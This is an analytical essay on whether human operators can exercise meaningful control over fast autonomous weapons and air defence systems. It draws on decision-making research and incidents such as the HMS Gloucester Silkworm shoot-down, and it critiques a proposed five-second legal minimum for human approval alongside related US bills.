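Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that human control over such systems has become meaningless in two senses. Operators can't deliberate, because the machines are too fast, the tasks too complex and the demands on the crew too heavy. Human control has also shrunk as machines have taken over more tasks. Bode and Watts fear that militaries now accept this reduced role as normal.

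In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz builds on Sharkey's distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. The faster and more independent the machine, she argues, the less likely its operator is to think deliberately, and ship defences such as Phalanx finish their work within a few seconds. She also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine handles data faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off.

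Neither work puts the argument quite so baldly, but it comes down to this:

1. An operator's consent amounts to control only if she deliberates first.
2. Deliberation takes longer than a fast engagement allows.
3. So her consent to a fast engagement is empty.

Step 2 holds for an operator with no prior picture of the situation, who may need 8 to 12 seconds just to take in a simple scene, but not for air defence in general. The captain of the Vincennes had 220 seconds, and a slow drone can leave a crew several minutes. Bode and Watts also chose their four systems because those systems had failed, so their sample is as skewed as that of the official inquiries.

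Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, thinks training can make soldiers' rule-of-thumb responses faster, up to a point, but can't speed up their reflective reasoning. She adds that dividing thinking into these two kinds is controversial. An officer who thinks "that track looks odd, check its height" seems to be doing a bit of both.

Step 1 is more doubtful. Bode and Watts say an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and have the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice. She can learn about the system before her shift and much of the situation before the alert. Only the scrutiny has to happen during the confirmation window, and it may take only one look at the right number.

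Schwarz also allows for quick decisions, perhaps more than she intends. Drawing on research into military decision-making, she says that operators can intervene meaningfully only if what they see matches a mental model in their long-term memory. That sounds more like recognition than deliberation. Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome some of the operators' limitations, but objects that frequent software updates change the machine they are trying to learn.

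### Deciding by recognition

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed firefighting commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents. They examined 156 decisions and expected the commanders to have compared at least a few options. The commanders said they hadn't compared any, and they had made more than 80% of the decisions in under a minute.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, explains this with the recognition-primed decision model, which covers three situations:

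- The situation looks familiar. The commander knows which cues matter, what should happen next and what people usually do about it, and does that.
- Something doesn't fit. The commander tries to build a story that explains the evidence and, if there are several stories, picks the most plausible.
- The situation is clear, but the usual response might not work. The commander imagines carrying it out, repairs any flaws and moves on to the next most typical response only if the repairs fail.

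In each case the commander takes the first workable option instead of looking for the best one, which makes sense when the fire is growing in the meantime.

A naval officer who sees a track approaching at five times the speed of sound is in the first situation. If the track is low, fairly fast and on the path that friendly jets use to return to their carrier, she is probably in the second, and has to work out whether the track is better explained by a missile or by a jet with a broken transponder. She might recognise the first track in two or three seconds, but working out the second could easily take much longer. Klein's figure of "under a minute" doesn't show how long, because it covers both 5 seconds and 50.

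*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied the same question on Aegis cruisers. The researchers interviewed 31 people about 14 incidents and identified 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was going on. In about 87% of the steps they took to work that out, officers matched events to ones they had experienced before, and in 12% they built a story to explain the events. When choosing what to do, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Klein, who also worked on this research, reports that captains and tactical action officers compared options in less than 5% of cases.

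If control requires weighing alternatives, then these officers hardly ever controlled their weapons, even when they had time to spare. A critic could accept that conclusion, but would then be objecting to how experienced people decide, and neither more time nor simpler machines would resolve that objection.

Still, the recognition research is not enough to show that a decision of a few seconds is a judgment. Klein (2008) defines making a decision as committing oneself to a course of action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never compares them. An operator who approves every recommendation meets that definition because she could have refused. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish making a judgment from pressing a button by reflex.

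The studies also don't report how often the officers were right. Klein explains that his field concentrates on tasks with no right answer and therefore treats experts' strategies as the standard. But identification has a right answer, because an aircraft either is an airliner or isn't. The crew of the Vincennes thought they recognised an attacking fighter, but the aircraft was an airliner. The 94% describes how officers chose, and they could rely on recognition that often with any d′, including zero.

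A badly designed screen can influence even highly experienced officers. In one experiment, naval officers trained in air warfare looked at snapshots of an airspace alongside a list of possible responses. They tended to order whatever kind of response the list offered, and the highly experienced officers did so as much as the others. A console with only fire and hold buttons may influence its operator in the same way.

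Some designers prefer to show the odds that a track is hostile. Freeman (1998), in *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making*, objects that a figure such as 70% hostile gives an officer an average instead of a coherent picture, and that people can't plan for an average. If he is right, a percentage will give little help to an officer who relies on recognition and has only a few seconds.

### HMS Gloucester and the wrong explanation

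In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was escorting the American battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Michael Riley, an officer on the Gloucester, was watching the radar as American jets flew back to their carrier. A new blip looked just like the others, but within seconds Riley sensed that it was a missile.

He was right. It was an Iraqi Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile, and the Gloucester shot it down. A British commander said at the time that the ship fired two missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the attack, according to an Associated Press report reproduced on the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

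Riley believed he had noticed the blip moving faster than a jet, but experts who replayed the radar tapes found that he couldn't have worked out its speed in the time he had. Connors reports in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions* that further analysis showed the Silkworm had flown lower than the jets, so it took longer to emerge from the radar clutter over the land. This meant it was farther out to sea when Riley first saw it clearly, which made it seem faster. He had watched so many returning jets that he noticed the difference without knowing what it was.

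Riley's decision was a judgment in the sense that matters here, since he would presumably have taken the blip for a jet if it had emerged where the jets usually did. It was a judgment even though he couldn't give the correct reason for it. But a rule requiring officers to justify each shot would have caused trouble, because a supervisor checking his claim about speed would have found nothing to support it and might have refused to fire.

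Riley's mistake is also a problem for the recognition research, because much of it relies on experts' accounts of their own decisions. Riley was wrong only about which cue he had used, but fire commanders could also be wrong about whether they compared options.

The case is weak evidence for very short windows. Riley became suspicious within seconds, but the ship took up to 50 seconds to fire, and nobody counts the officers who had the same feeling about a friendly jet. Suppose an officer feels alarmed by 99% of missiles and only 1% of friendly jets. His d′ would be about 4.7, far above the 2.8 that the Stinger teams in New Mexico achieved under good conditions. If a thousand jets return for every missile that arrives, he will feel alarmed about 11 times, and 10 of those alarms will be about friendly jets. His alarm would therefore be a good reason to check the track, but not to shoot it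 down.

### When a hunch deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition, and Klein for studying its successes. They spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, then published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* in 2009. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers regular cues and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when a situation has no regular cues to learn.

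How far an air defence crew meets these conditions depends on what it is trying to recognise.

| What the crew has to recognise | Regular cues | Prompt feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A ballistic missile | Yes, its speed and height | Some, in exercises or a long campaign |
| Ordinary friendly traffic | Yes, while routes and procedures stay the same | Plenty, because the aircraft land |
| A cruise missile among returning jets | Few | Very little outside exercises |
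| A wrong recommendation from newly updated software | Unknown | Only if someone finds and reports the error |

Riley had plenty of feedback about jets and, as far as anyone has reported, none about Silkworms. He had learned what normal traffic looked like. Other crews can learn that too, and their sense of what is normal may be their most trustworthy intuition. But an abnormal contact isn't necessarily hostile, since it could be a lost airliner or a damaged friendly jet.

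The cues also change. An enemy who knows which route the jets take can send a missile along it. On the Gettysburg, a faulty IFF system changed what a missing reply meant. Software updates may also make a crew's sense of when the machine tends to be wrong out of date. Schwarz treats these updates as a reason to doubt that operators can ever learn the systems, but a navy could update less often, or retest its crews after each update and restrict automatic recommendations until their scores recover.

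Exercises can give crews the feedback that real engagements don't, but they teach only the cues their designers put in. Before anyone analysed the Gloucester's tapes, nobody knew about the cue Riley used, so no designer could have deliberately included it. Crews who train on recordings of real radar would at least have a chance to pick up such cues.

Even a well-trained crew recognises only what an object is and what people usually do about it. Schwarz wants more from a person who is about to kill someone, including the capacity to feel pity or make an exception. This objection matters little in missile defence because a missile carries no one, though it still applies if the supposed missile might be a crewed jet. It matters much more when the target is a person on the ground, where a quick sense that a man looks like a fighter may just be the automatic thinking Sharkey warned about.

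### Judgments made before the target appears

Defenders of fast weapons can also concede that the operator has no time to judge, but argue that somebody judged earlier. Before the engagement, people chose where the weapon could fire, at what kinds of target, and when to switch on automatic fire.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco develops this view in a three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies*. She summarises the series in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders limit the area, the kinds of target and the hours of operation. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary, but Trabucco thinks that in some ways they have the least control of the three. She wants states to specify who exercises judgment, when and where, instead of relying on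 the operator to catch every earlier mistake.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) goes further and argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon they can no longer contact. Its best example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find targets. The weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farm vehicles are very unlikely to be.

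In this example the earlier judgment is better than any an operator could make in the last few seconds. An operator who saw only the weapon's sensor data couldn't tell tanks from bulldozers, so her d′ would be zero however long she looked. The commander can do better because she knows when farmers work, which the sensors can't detect.

Wood's idea of control is very broad, though. He says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it and is merely using it with gross negligence. That may be right about blame. But if someone can have control with no idea what the bullet will hit, showing that a commander had control doesn't show that anyone judged the target.

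Devitt proposes writing the earlier judgment down in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives that tell doctors how to treat patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would draw it up after working with the weapon in trials and simulations, where they would slow down fast engagements so that people could work through each decision, and speed up long, dull ones so that people stayed alert. This is a practical way to give people time to deliberate. The medical comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because patients sign for themselves and a doctor can usually consider whether the directive fits the case.

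In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command altogether. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and leaves the method to subordinates. In their view, demanding control over every action of an increasingly autonomous machine is micromanagement.

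But commanders can let human subordinates choose the method partly because those subordinates understand the purpose and will depart from the plan when following it would defeat that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Unlike Wood's anti-tank weapon, a lieutenant ordered to destroy tanks will probably spare a bulldozer without needing a rule about bulldozers.

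### Who turns up the automation

Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit, may apply the idea of earlier judgment on a very large scale. Its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said on 14 September 2026 that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military can add more and more automation as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reported that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the system.

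In peacetime there should be almost nothing to shoot at, so people would approve every shot when there were hardly any, and a smaller share as the shooting increased. There is a reasonable case for this. An interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and the orbit has brought the interceptor within range. If hundreds of missiles were launched at once, nobody could approve each shot in time. Most of the tracks in such an attack would also be real missiles or decoys, so a given shot would be less likely to hit something innocent.

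Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they compare Guetlein's plan to a slider that sets the level of automation, and they ask who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and which engagements the machine must not carry out. They also have to decide what happens when a track could be either a launch or debris, or when an enemy has learned what makes the Americans add automation. Gopalaswamy and Dant think doctrine and law should settle these questions in advance, as they have for nuclear weapons.

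Their model is Israel's civil defence service, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. People wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good precedent for writing rules early, but a false siren only sends people to shelters, whereas an interceptor fired by mistake could destroy a rocket carrying astronauts. The Israelis also had the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Golden Dome's operators can rehearse against simulations, but they may never have thousands of real attacks to learn from.

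### The target nobody had in mind

Bode and Watts think all forms of control matter, but they call the interaction between person and machine decisive because it takes place when someone uses the weapon on a particular target. They reject the idea that earlier judgments are enough on their own. Article 36 similarly called for control over "individual attacks" in 2013. A commander who wrote a rule last week judged a kind of target, and the object now in front of the weapon may fit her description even though she never meant to attack it.

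Wood replies that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out existing anti-missile systems and make anti-tank mines and long-range artillery morally suspect. This is a strong point about missile defence, but mines are a less helpful example for him. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because the person who lays one cannot know who will step on it.

An earlier judgment can lead a weapon to fire at the wrong thing, even when it comes only moments before. During the Silkworm attack, the Missouri's crew switched their four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The order was sensible with a missile on the way, and the Missouri's guns didn't fire. But a Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, also in automatic mode, shot at the chaff (strips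 that confuse radar) that the Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the battleship.

Trabucco's essay for West Point's Modern War Institute contains an invented case that could support either answer. A drone classifies the occupants of a vehicle in a remote area as enemy forces, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating, so the drone strikes without an answer and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco says it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because a planner had earlier authorised strikes in remote areas.

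She is right that the planner shares responsibility. But the vehicle was in a remote area, so the strike complied with the planner's rule, and the rule did not help identify who was inside. The earlier choice that mattered most was to let the drone fire if the operator did not respond. If the designers had made it hold fire instead, the operator's doubt would have saved six people, though the same setting would let a real enemy reach the houses.

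Rules also go out of date. Suppose a commander allows automatic fire at anything low, fast and silent in a certain stretch of sea, where nine out of ten such objects are hostile. Then a carrier arrives, and for every nine hostile objects there are now five friendly jets with faulty transponders instead of one. The share of correct shots falls from 90% to 64%, although neither the rule nor the weapon has changed. (The numbers are invented.)

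A person has more than five seconds to notice that a carrier has arrived. Someone who can't identify each target in time may still be able to check every half hour whether the assumptions behind the rule hold, and switch the weapon back to manual if they don't. Commanders could make this check harder to skip by giving every automatic setting an expiry time.

The remaining case is a track that appears unexpectedly in mixed traffic, fits no pattern the crew has learned, and meets the rule for firing only by coincidence. An operator with a few seconds to decide and no better evidence coming is close to guessing.

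## Should the law set a minimum number of seconds?

In its April 2026 paper, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, gives more detail in an article on the group's website. The rule would normally cover attacks on people and on "platforms", which presumably means vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that stop weapons already in flight, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by hitting incoming rockets within milliseconds.

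### What exactly would wait

The April paper says the rule would make human approval the default, but the article requires only that five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation and the engagement. A weapon that paused for five seconds and then fired unless someone objected would comply. The drone in Trabucco's invented case, which gave its operator 12 seconds and then struck without an answer, would also comply. To make human approval the default, a law would have to require the weapon to hold fire if nobody answers.

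The law would also have to specify whether the delay comes before the operator can approve a shot or between her approval and the shot. Suppose she can approve after one second and the weapon then waits another four. Unless she can still cancel, she can't act on anything she sees in those four seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 56 metres. If the approval button stays locked for five seconds instead, she has the latest evidence in front of her when she decides.

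### Three seconds and seven seconds

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness. Their understanding then improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. These figures rest mainly on the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which people watched clips of motorway traffic and then rebuilt the scene.

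None of those clips lasted five seconds. The table shows how much participants improved from one clip length to another. Each figure is an effect size, the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change in clip length | Counting cars | Placing cars | Judging speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s to 3 s | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
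| 3 s to 7 s | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 7 s to 12 s | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 12 s to 20 s | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.78 |

Between 3 and 7 seconds, where ARI expects understanding to build, participants hardly improved on these three measures. They did get better at reproducing the overall layout (0.56), and they felt much more strongly that they had enough time (1.04). They improved more between 7 and 12 seconds, where ARI expects diminishing returns.

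Each participant saw only four clips of each length, and some scenes were harder than others, so the differences between one clip length and the next are unreliable. Lu and colleagues conclude that the largest gains in counting cars came within seven seconds. But they give 12 seconds for positions and found no limit for speeds, so ARI chose the measure that levels off early.

The three-second minimum in their paper comes from a pilot study in which seven people watched traffic and pressed the space bar once they felt ready to take over the driving. The shortest time was 3 seconds, but people generally found 12 seconds sufficient.

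People can also learn something useful in well under three seconds. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones after seeing an X-ray for a quarter of a second. With unlimited time, they detected 98% of the obvious cancers and 74% of the subtle ones. Viewers need longer to take in moving traffic because they have to look in several places.

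The best support for a minimum of about five seconds is a simulator study by Mok and colleagues, which the same paper cites. Few drivers who had two seconds to take over got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. That suggests the minimum for drivers is between two and five seconds, but drivers have to get their hands on the wheel and steer as well as decide.

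### A map that was ten seconds old

ARI also sets an upper limit in its article. It says that delays of about ten seconds in position updates made combat identification significantly worse, and infers that waiting longer than that can have real drawbacks. The evidence appears to come from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, which Bryant and Smith published in 2011 and the April paper cites.

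Bryant and Smith had volunteers play a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked past one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot the enemies and spare the friends. They could call up a map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots showed where the friends had been ten seconds earlier.

With the old map, the 24 volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends, even when they knew about the lag. They became more willing to shoot at anything. Their d′, a measure of how well they told friends from enemies, did not change significantly. It should fall when wrong shots increase and the hit rate stays about the same, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop.

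The ten seconds was therefore the age of the information, and nobody had to wait that long before shooting. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, because they couldn't tell when a volunteer had noticed a figure. They also call the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary".

If anything, the experiment supports allowing more time to decide. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second appears on such a map 15 metres behind his real position. A soldier who can wait ten seconds will see whether a blue dot reaches the spot where the figure was standing.

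The study's other experiment is more useful to a lawmaker. An up-to-date map or a rifle-mounted IFF device raised the volunteers' d′, so they shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did without help. A law setting a minimum number of seconds would not provide this extra evidence.

### A five-second floor and a ten-second problem

ARI also says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the operator can't process a recommendation and override it, so manual control is no different from automatic. If that is true, a five-second window still wouldn't give the operator enough time to override the recommendation.

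According to ARI's article, the minimum doesn't solve this problem but can make a solution possible. That is hard to reconcile with the April paper's claim that no amount of training or interface design can compensate for a window too short for human thought.

ARI could remove the contradiction by dropping the ten-second claim, which comes from the Patriot shoot-downs, but the proposal would then lose its main example. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

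### Who would get the five seconds

The exemptions are sensible, because a compulsory five-second wait would use up most of the time in the illustrative case where a missile leaves a person 7 seconds. But they also mean that the minimum wouldn't apply when people have the least time, and whether an exemption applies depends on how the crew or its computer identifies the target.

In four of the five mistaken shoot-downs described earlier, the crew or the computer thought a missile was coming, so a similar rule would probably have exempted the shot. In the fifth, the captain of the Vincennes had 220 seconds. So a five-second minimum would probably have added no time in any of them.

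The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza would also comply. The rule would matter most for newer weapons, such as a drone that finds a vehicle or person on its own and could attack immediately.

Even these weapons pose a problem, because nobody can send approval to a drone that has lost radio contact. ARI calls jammed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. In a war with constant jamming, commanders might need the waiver for most missions, and Congress would receive so many notifications that they would mean little.

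### The case for a number

A minimum number of seconds is easy to enforce because an inspector can check the software and the time-stamped log without guessing what the operator was thinking. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" includes nothing an inspector can check as easily, and ARI points out that an operator who merely scans a recommendation can satisfy it.

ARI's rule would also make a commander justify removing the human, either by requesting a waiver or by showing that an exemption applied. At present, someone who wants a human to approve each shot has to argue for it. ARI wants the rule settled soon, because once the military has bought a system and trained with it, people depend on it and resist changes.

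A legal minimum might also protect the operator. A superior could hardly reprimand her for failing to approve within two seconds if the button didn't work for the first five.

ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition", alongside training, good displays and a command culture that expects operators to question the machine, so it doesn't claim that five seconds is enough. But an operator who has already followed a track for a minute may need only a last look, so even "necessary" is too strong in her case. The rule would make her wait a few seconds unnecessarily, though this would often do little harm.

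### The case against

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired Lieutenant General Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, oppose a rigid rule of last-second approval. They imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already classified. They write that her click may become "a ritual". They would put most of the human judgment earlier, in the choice of area, targets and time limits, and require the strictest review for weapons that hunt people or operate in populated areas.

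They also doubt the value of the human check. They recall a general saying that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. If those figures held in battle, a gunner who overruled the machine whenever he disagreed would make identification much less accurate.

The machine's accuracy may not hold in a new place. ARI reports that the image recognition in Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, had been trained on pictures taken in the Middle East and was not useful in Ukraine until developers added local images. If a change of landscape cut the machine's accuracy to 70% (an invented figure), the gunner with the flash cards would be the better judge. But he would also need to know that the machine had become unreliable, and he wouldn't learn that by waiting five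 seconds.

The objection about tempo is serious. ARI concedes in its article that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed. It replies that American systems already have delays, and that even Aegis and Patriot keep supervisory windows "in the low single-digit seconds". This reply is weak, because such windows may be shorter than five seconds and the compulsory delay would add to existing ones.

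A minimum delay is a greater disadvantage in some fights than in others. Five seconds hardly matters when a drone is watching a parked truck, but it could decide a duel between two armed vehicles that have just seen each other. ARI would handle duels with a waiver, which a commander would have to sign before anyone knew whether a duel would occur.

A single minimum also suits few tasks. Checking a recommendation against evidence on the same screen takes perhaps 7 to 12 seconds, waiting for a pilot to answer a radio call takes longer, and a reviewer deciding whether a man is a militant may need hours. ARI replies that five seconds is only a minimum and commanders can require more. That is true, but a legal minimum may become the usual setting, because a designer who meets it can say the system complies.

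### Do forced waits improve decisions?

People who are free to answer early often don't use the extra time they are given, as happened with the students who matched faces. Locking the button until a minimum time had passed would prevent early answers, but people could still wait without looking at the evidence.

In one of the earlier experiments with AI advice, people with more time were more likely to correct a wrong prediction. But making people wait for the advice can lead them to accept less of it, whether or not it is correct.

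Suppose, for illustration, that an operator sees 90 right recommendations to fire and 10 wrong ones, and approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Her ability to tell them apart, measured as d′, is about 1.4. If a forced wait makes her more cautious but leaves d′ unchanged, she might approve 87% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She would then stop two more wrong shots but refuse to fire at about seven more real threats. That may be a good exchange for a strike on a house, but it may not be when defending a convoy under attack.

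The timing of the recommendation could matter more than the length of the wait. Under ARI's proposal, the clock starts when the machine makes its recommendation, so the operator would see the recommendation throughout the five seconds. A console could instead show her the track and the evidence for five seconds before revealing the recommendation, which would take just as long but give her a chance to form her own view first. A navy could test both versions with the same crews and compare their d′.

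### Testing crews with planted mistakes

Besides the five seconds, ARI wants AI systems to pass a certification before the military buys them. Developers would have to document the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Such documentation might have exposed Maven's lack of images from Ukraine. But the certification would mostly cover the system and provide little evidence of whether an operator would notice its mistakes.

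A stricter certification would test the crew and the system together. Trained crews would work at operational speed while testers mixed wrong recommendations with right ones. The system would pass only if the crews rejected enough of the wrong recommendations without rejecting too many of the right ones. Testers would repeat this with different time limits for confirming a recommendation. The law would prescribe the test, and the results would set the minimum number of seconds for each system.

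Army research on infantry shows that something similar is feasible. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler varied the visibility and the reliability of an identification aid on soldiers' rifles. Both strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, but neither significantly changed how many enemies they missed. The aid didn't slow the soldiers in any practical way. The experiment didn't test different deadlines.

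Such a certification would need many trials. If crews must reject at least 80% of the planted mistakes to pass, a crew that really rejects 60% would pass about 17% of the time with 10 mistakes, but less than 1% of the time with 50. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a test with 50 mistakes needs 500 recommendations. At 30 seconds each, that takes just over four hours, which is reasonable for a weapon that will be in service for decades.

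Making the test realistic is harder. Crews who know they are being tested look for mistakes, and a manufacturer could plant ones that are easy to spot. In service, where the machine may be wrong only once in a thousand times, operators are likely to relax. Testers could hide occasional mistakes in routine simulator shifts, but planting a false "hostile" label on a console connected to live missiles would be dangerous.

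Two Senate bills from June 2026 partly address this. Under Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. This provision comes closest to this kind of certification, but it is optional and doesn't specify how many seconds are enough.

Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* doesn't specify a number of seconds either. It would require published benchmarks for how well people and machines work together, regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets manually, and retesting after major software updates. But it would require certification only for weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, so a system with a confirm button might never be tested.

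Kelly's bill would also create a register of incidents, including near misses and wrongly selected targets that nobody fired on. The register would begin to fill the gap in the record of real engagements.

### Other bills and the UN talks

Don Beyer and three House colleagues introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July. It sets no minimum time. For five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify each target with a second source not generated by AI alone. This rule would guarantee evidence, and the time needed to verify a target would depend on where that evidence was. It would do more than a five-second wait would if the reviewer's only information came from the machine.

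The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that engage incoming weapons, as ARI's proposal does. Schiff's bill handles these systems better. It exempts supervised defensive systems from its advance review unless their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. In those places, the military would have to show that the system can tell military targets from civilian ones. This requirement would apply at many airports, where a system is most likely to mistake an airliner for a missile.

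Other proposals use general wording. Representative Tom Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would bar autonomous weapons from using AI for offensive lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", unless the Secretary of Defense waived the ban. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate's draft defence bill uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead ARI and two other advocacy groups, urged both armed services committees in a joint letter to keep humans in control of lethal decisions. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

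A treaty with a fixed number of seconds looks even less likely. None of the eleven guiding principles that states affirmed at the UN talks in 2019 sets a time, and the United States has long held that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The Pentagon has also resisted firmer limits at home. In its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, it rejected extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.
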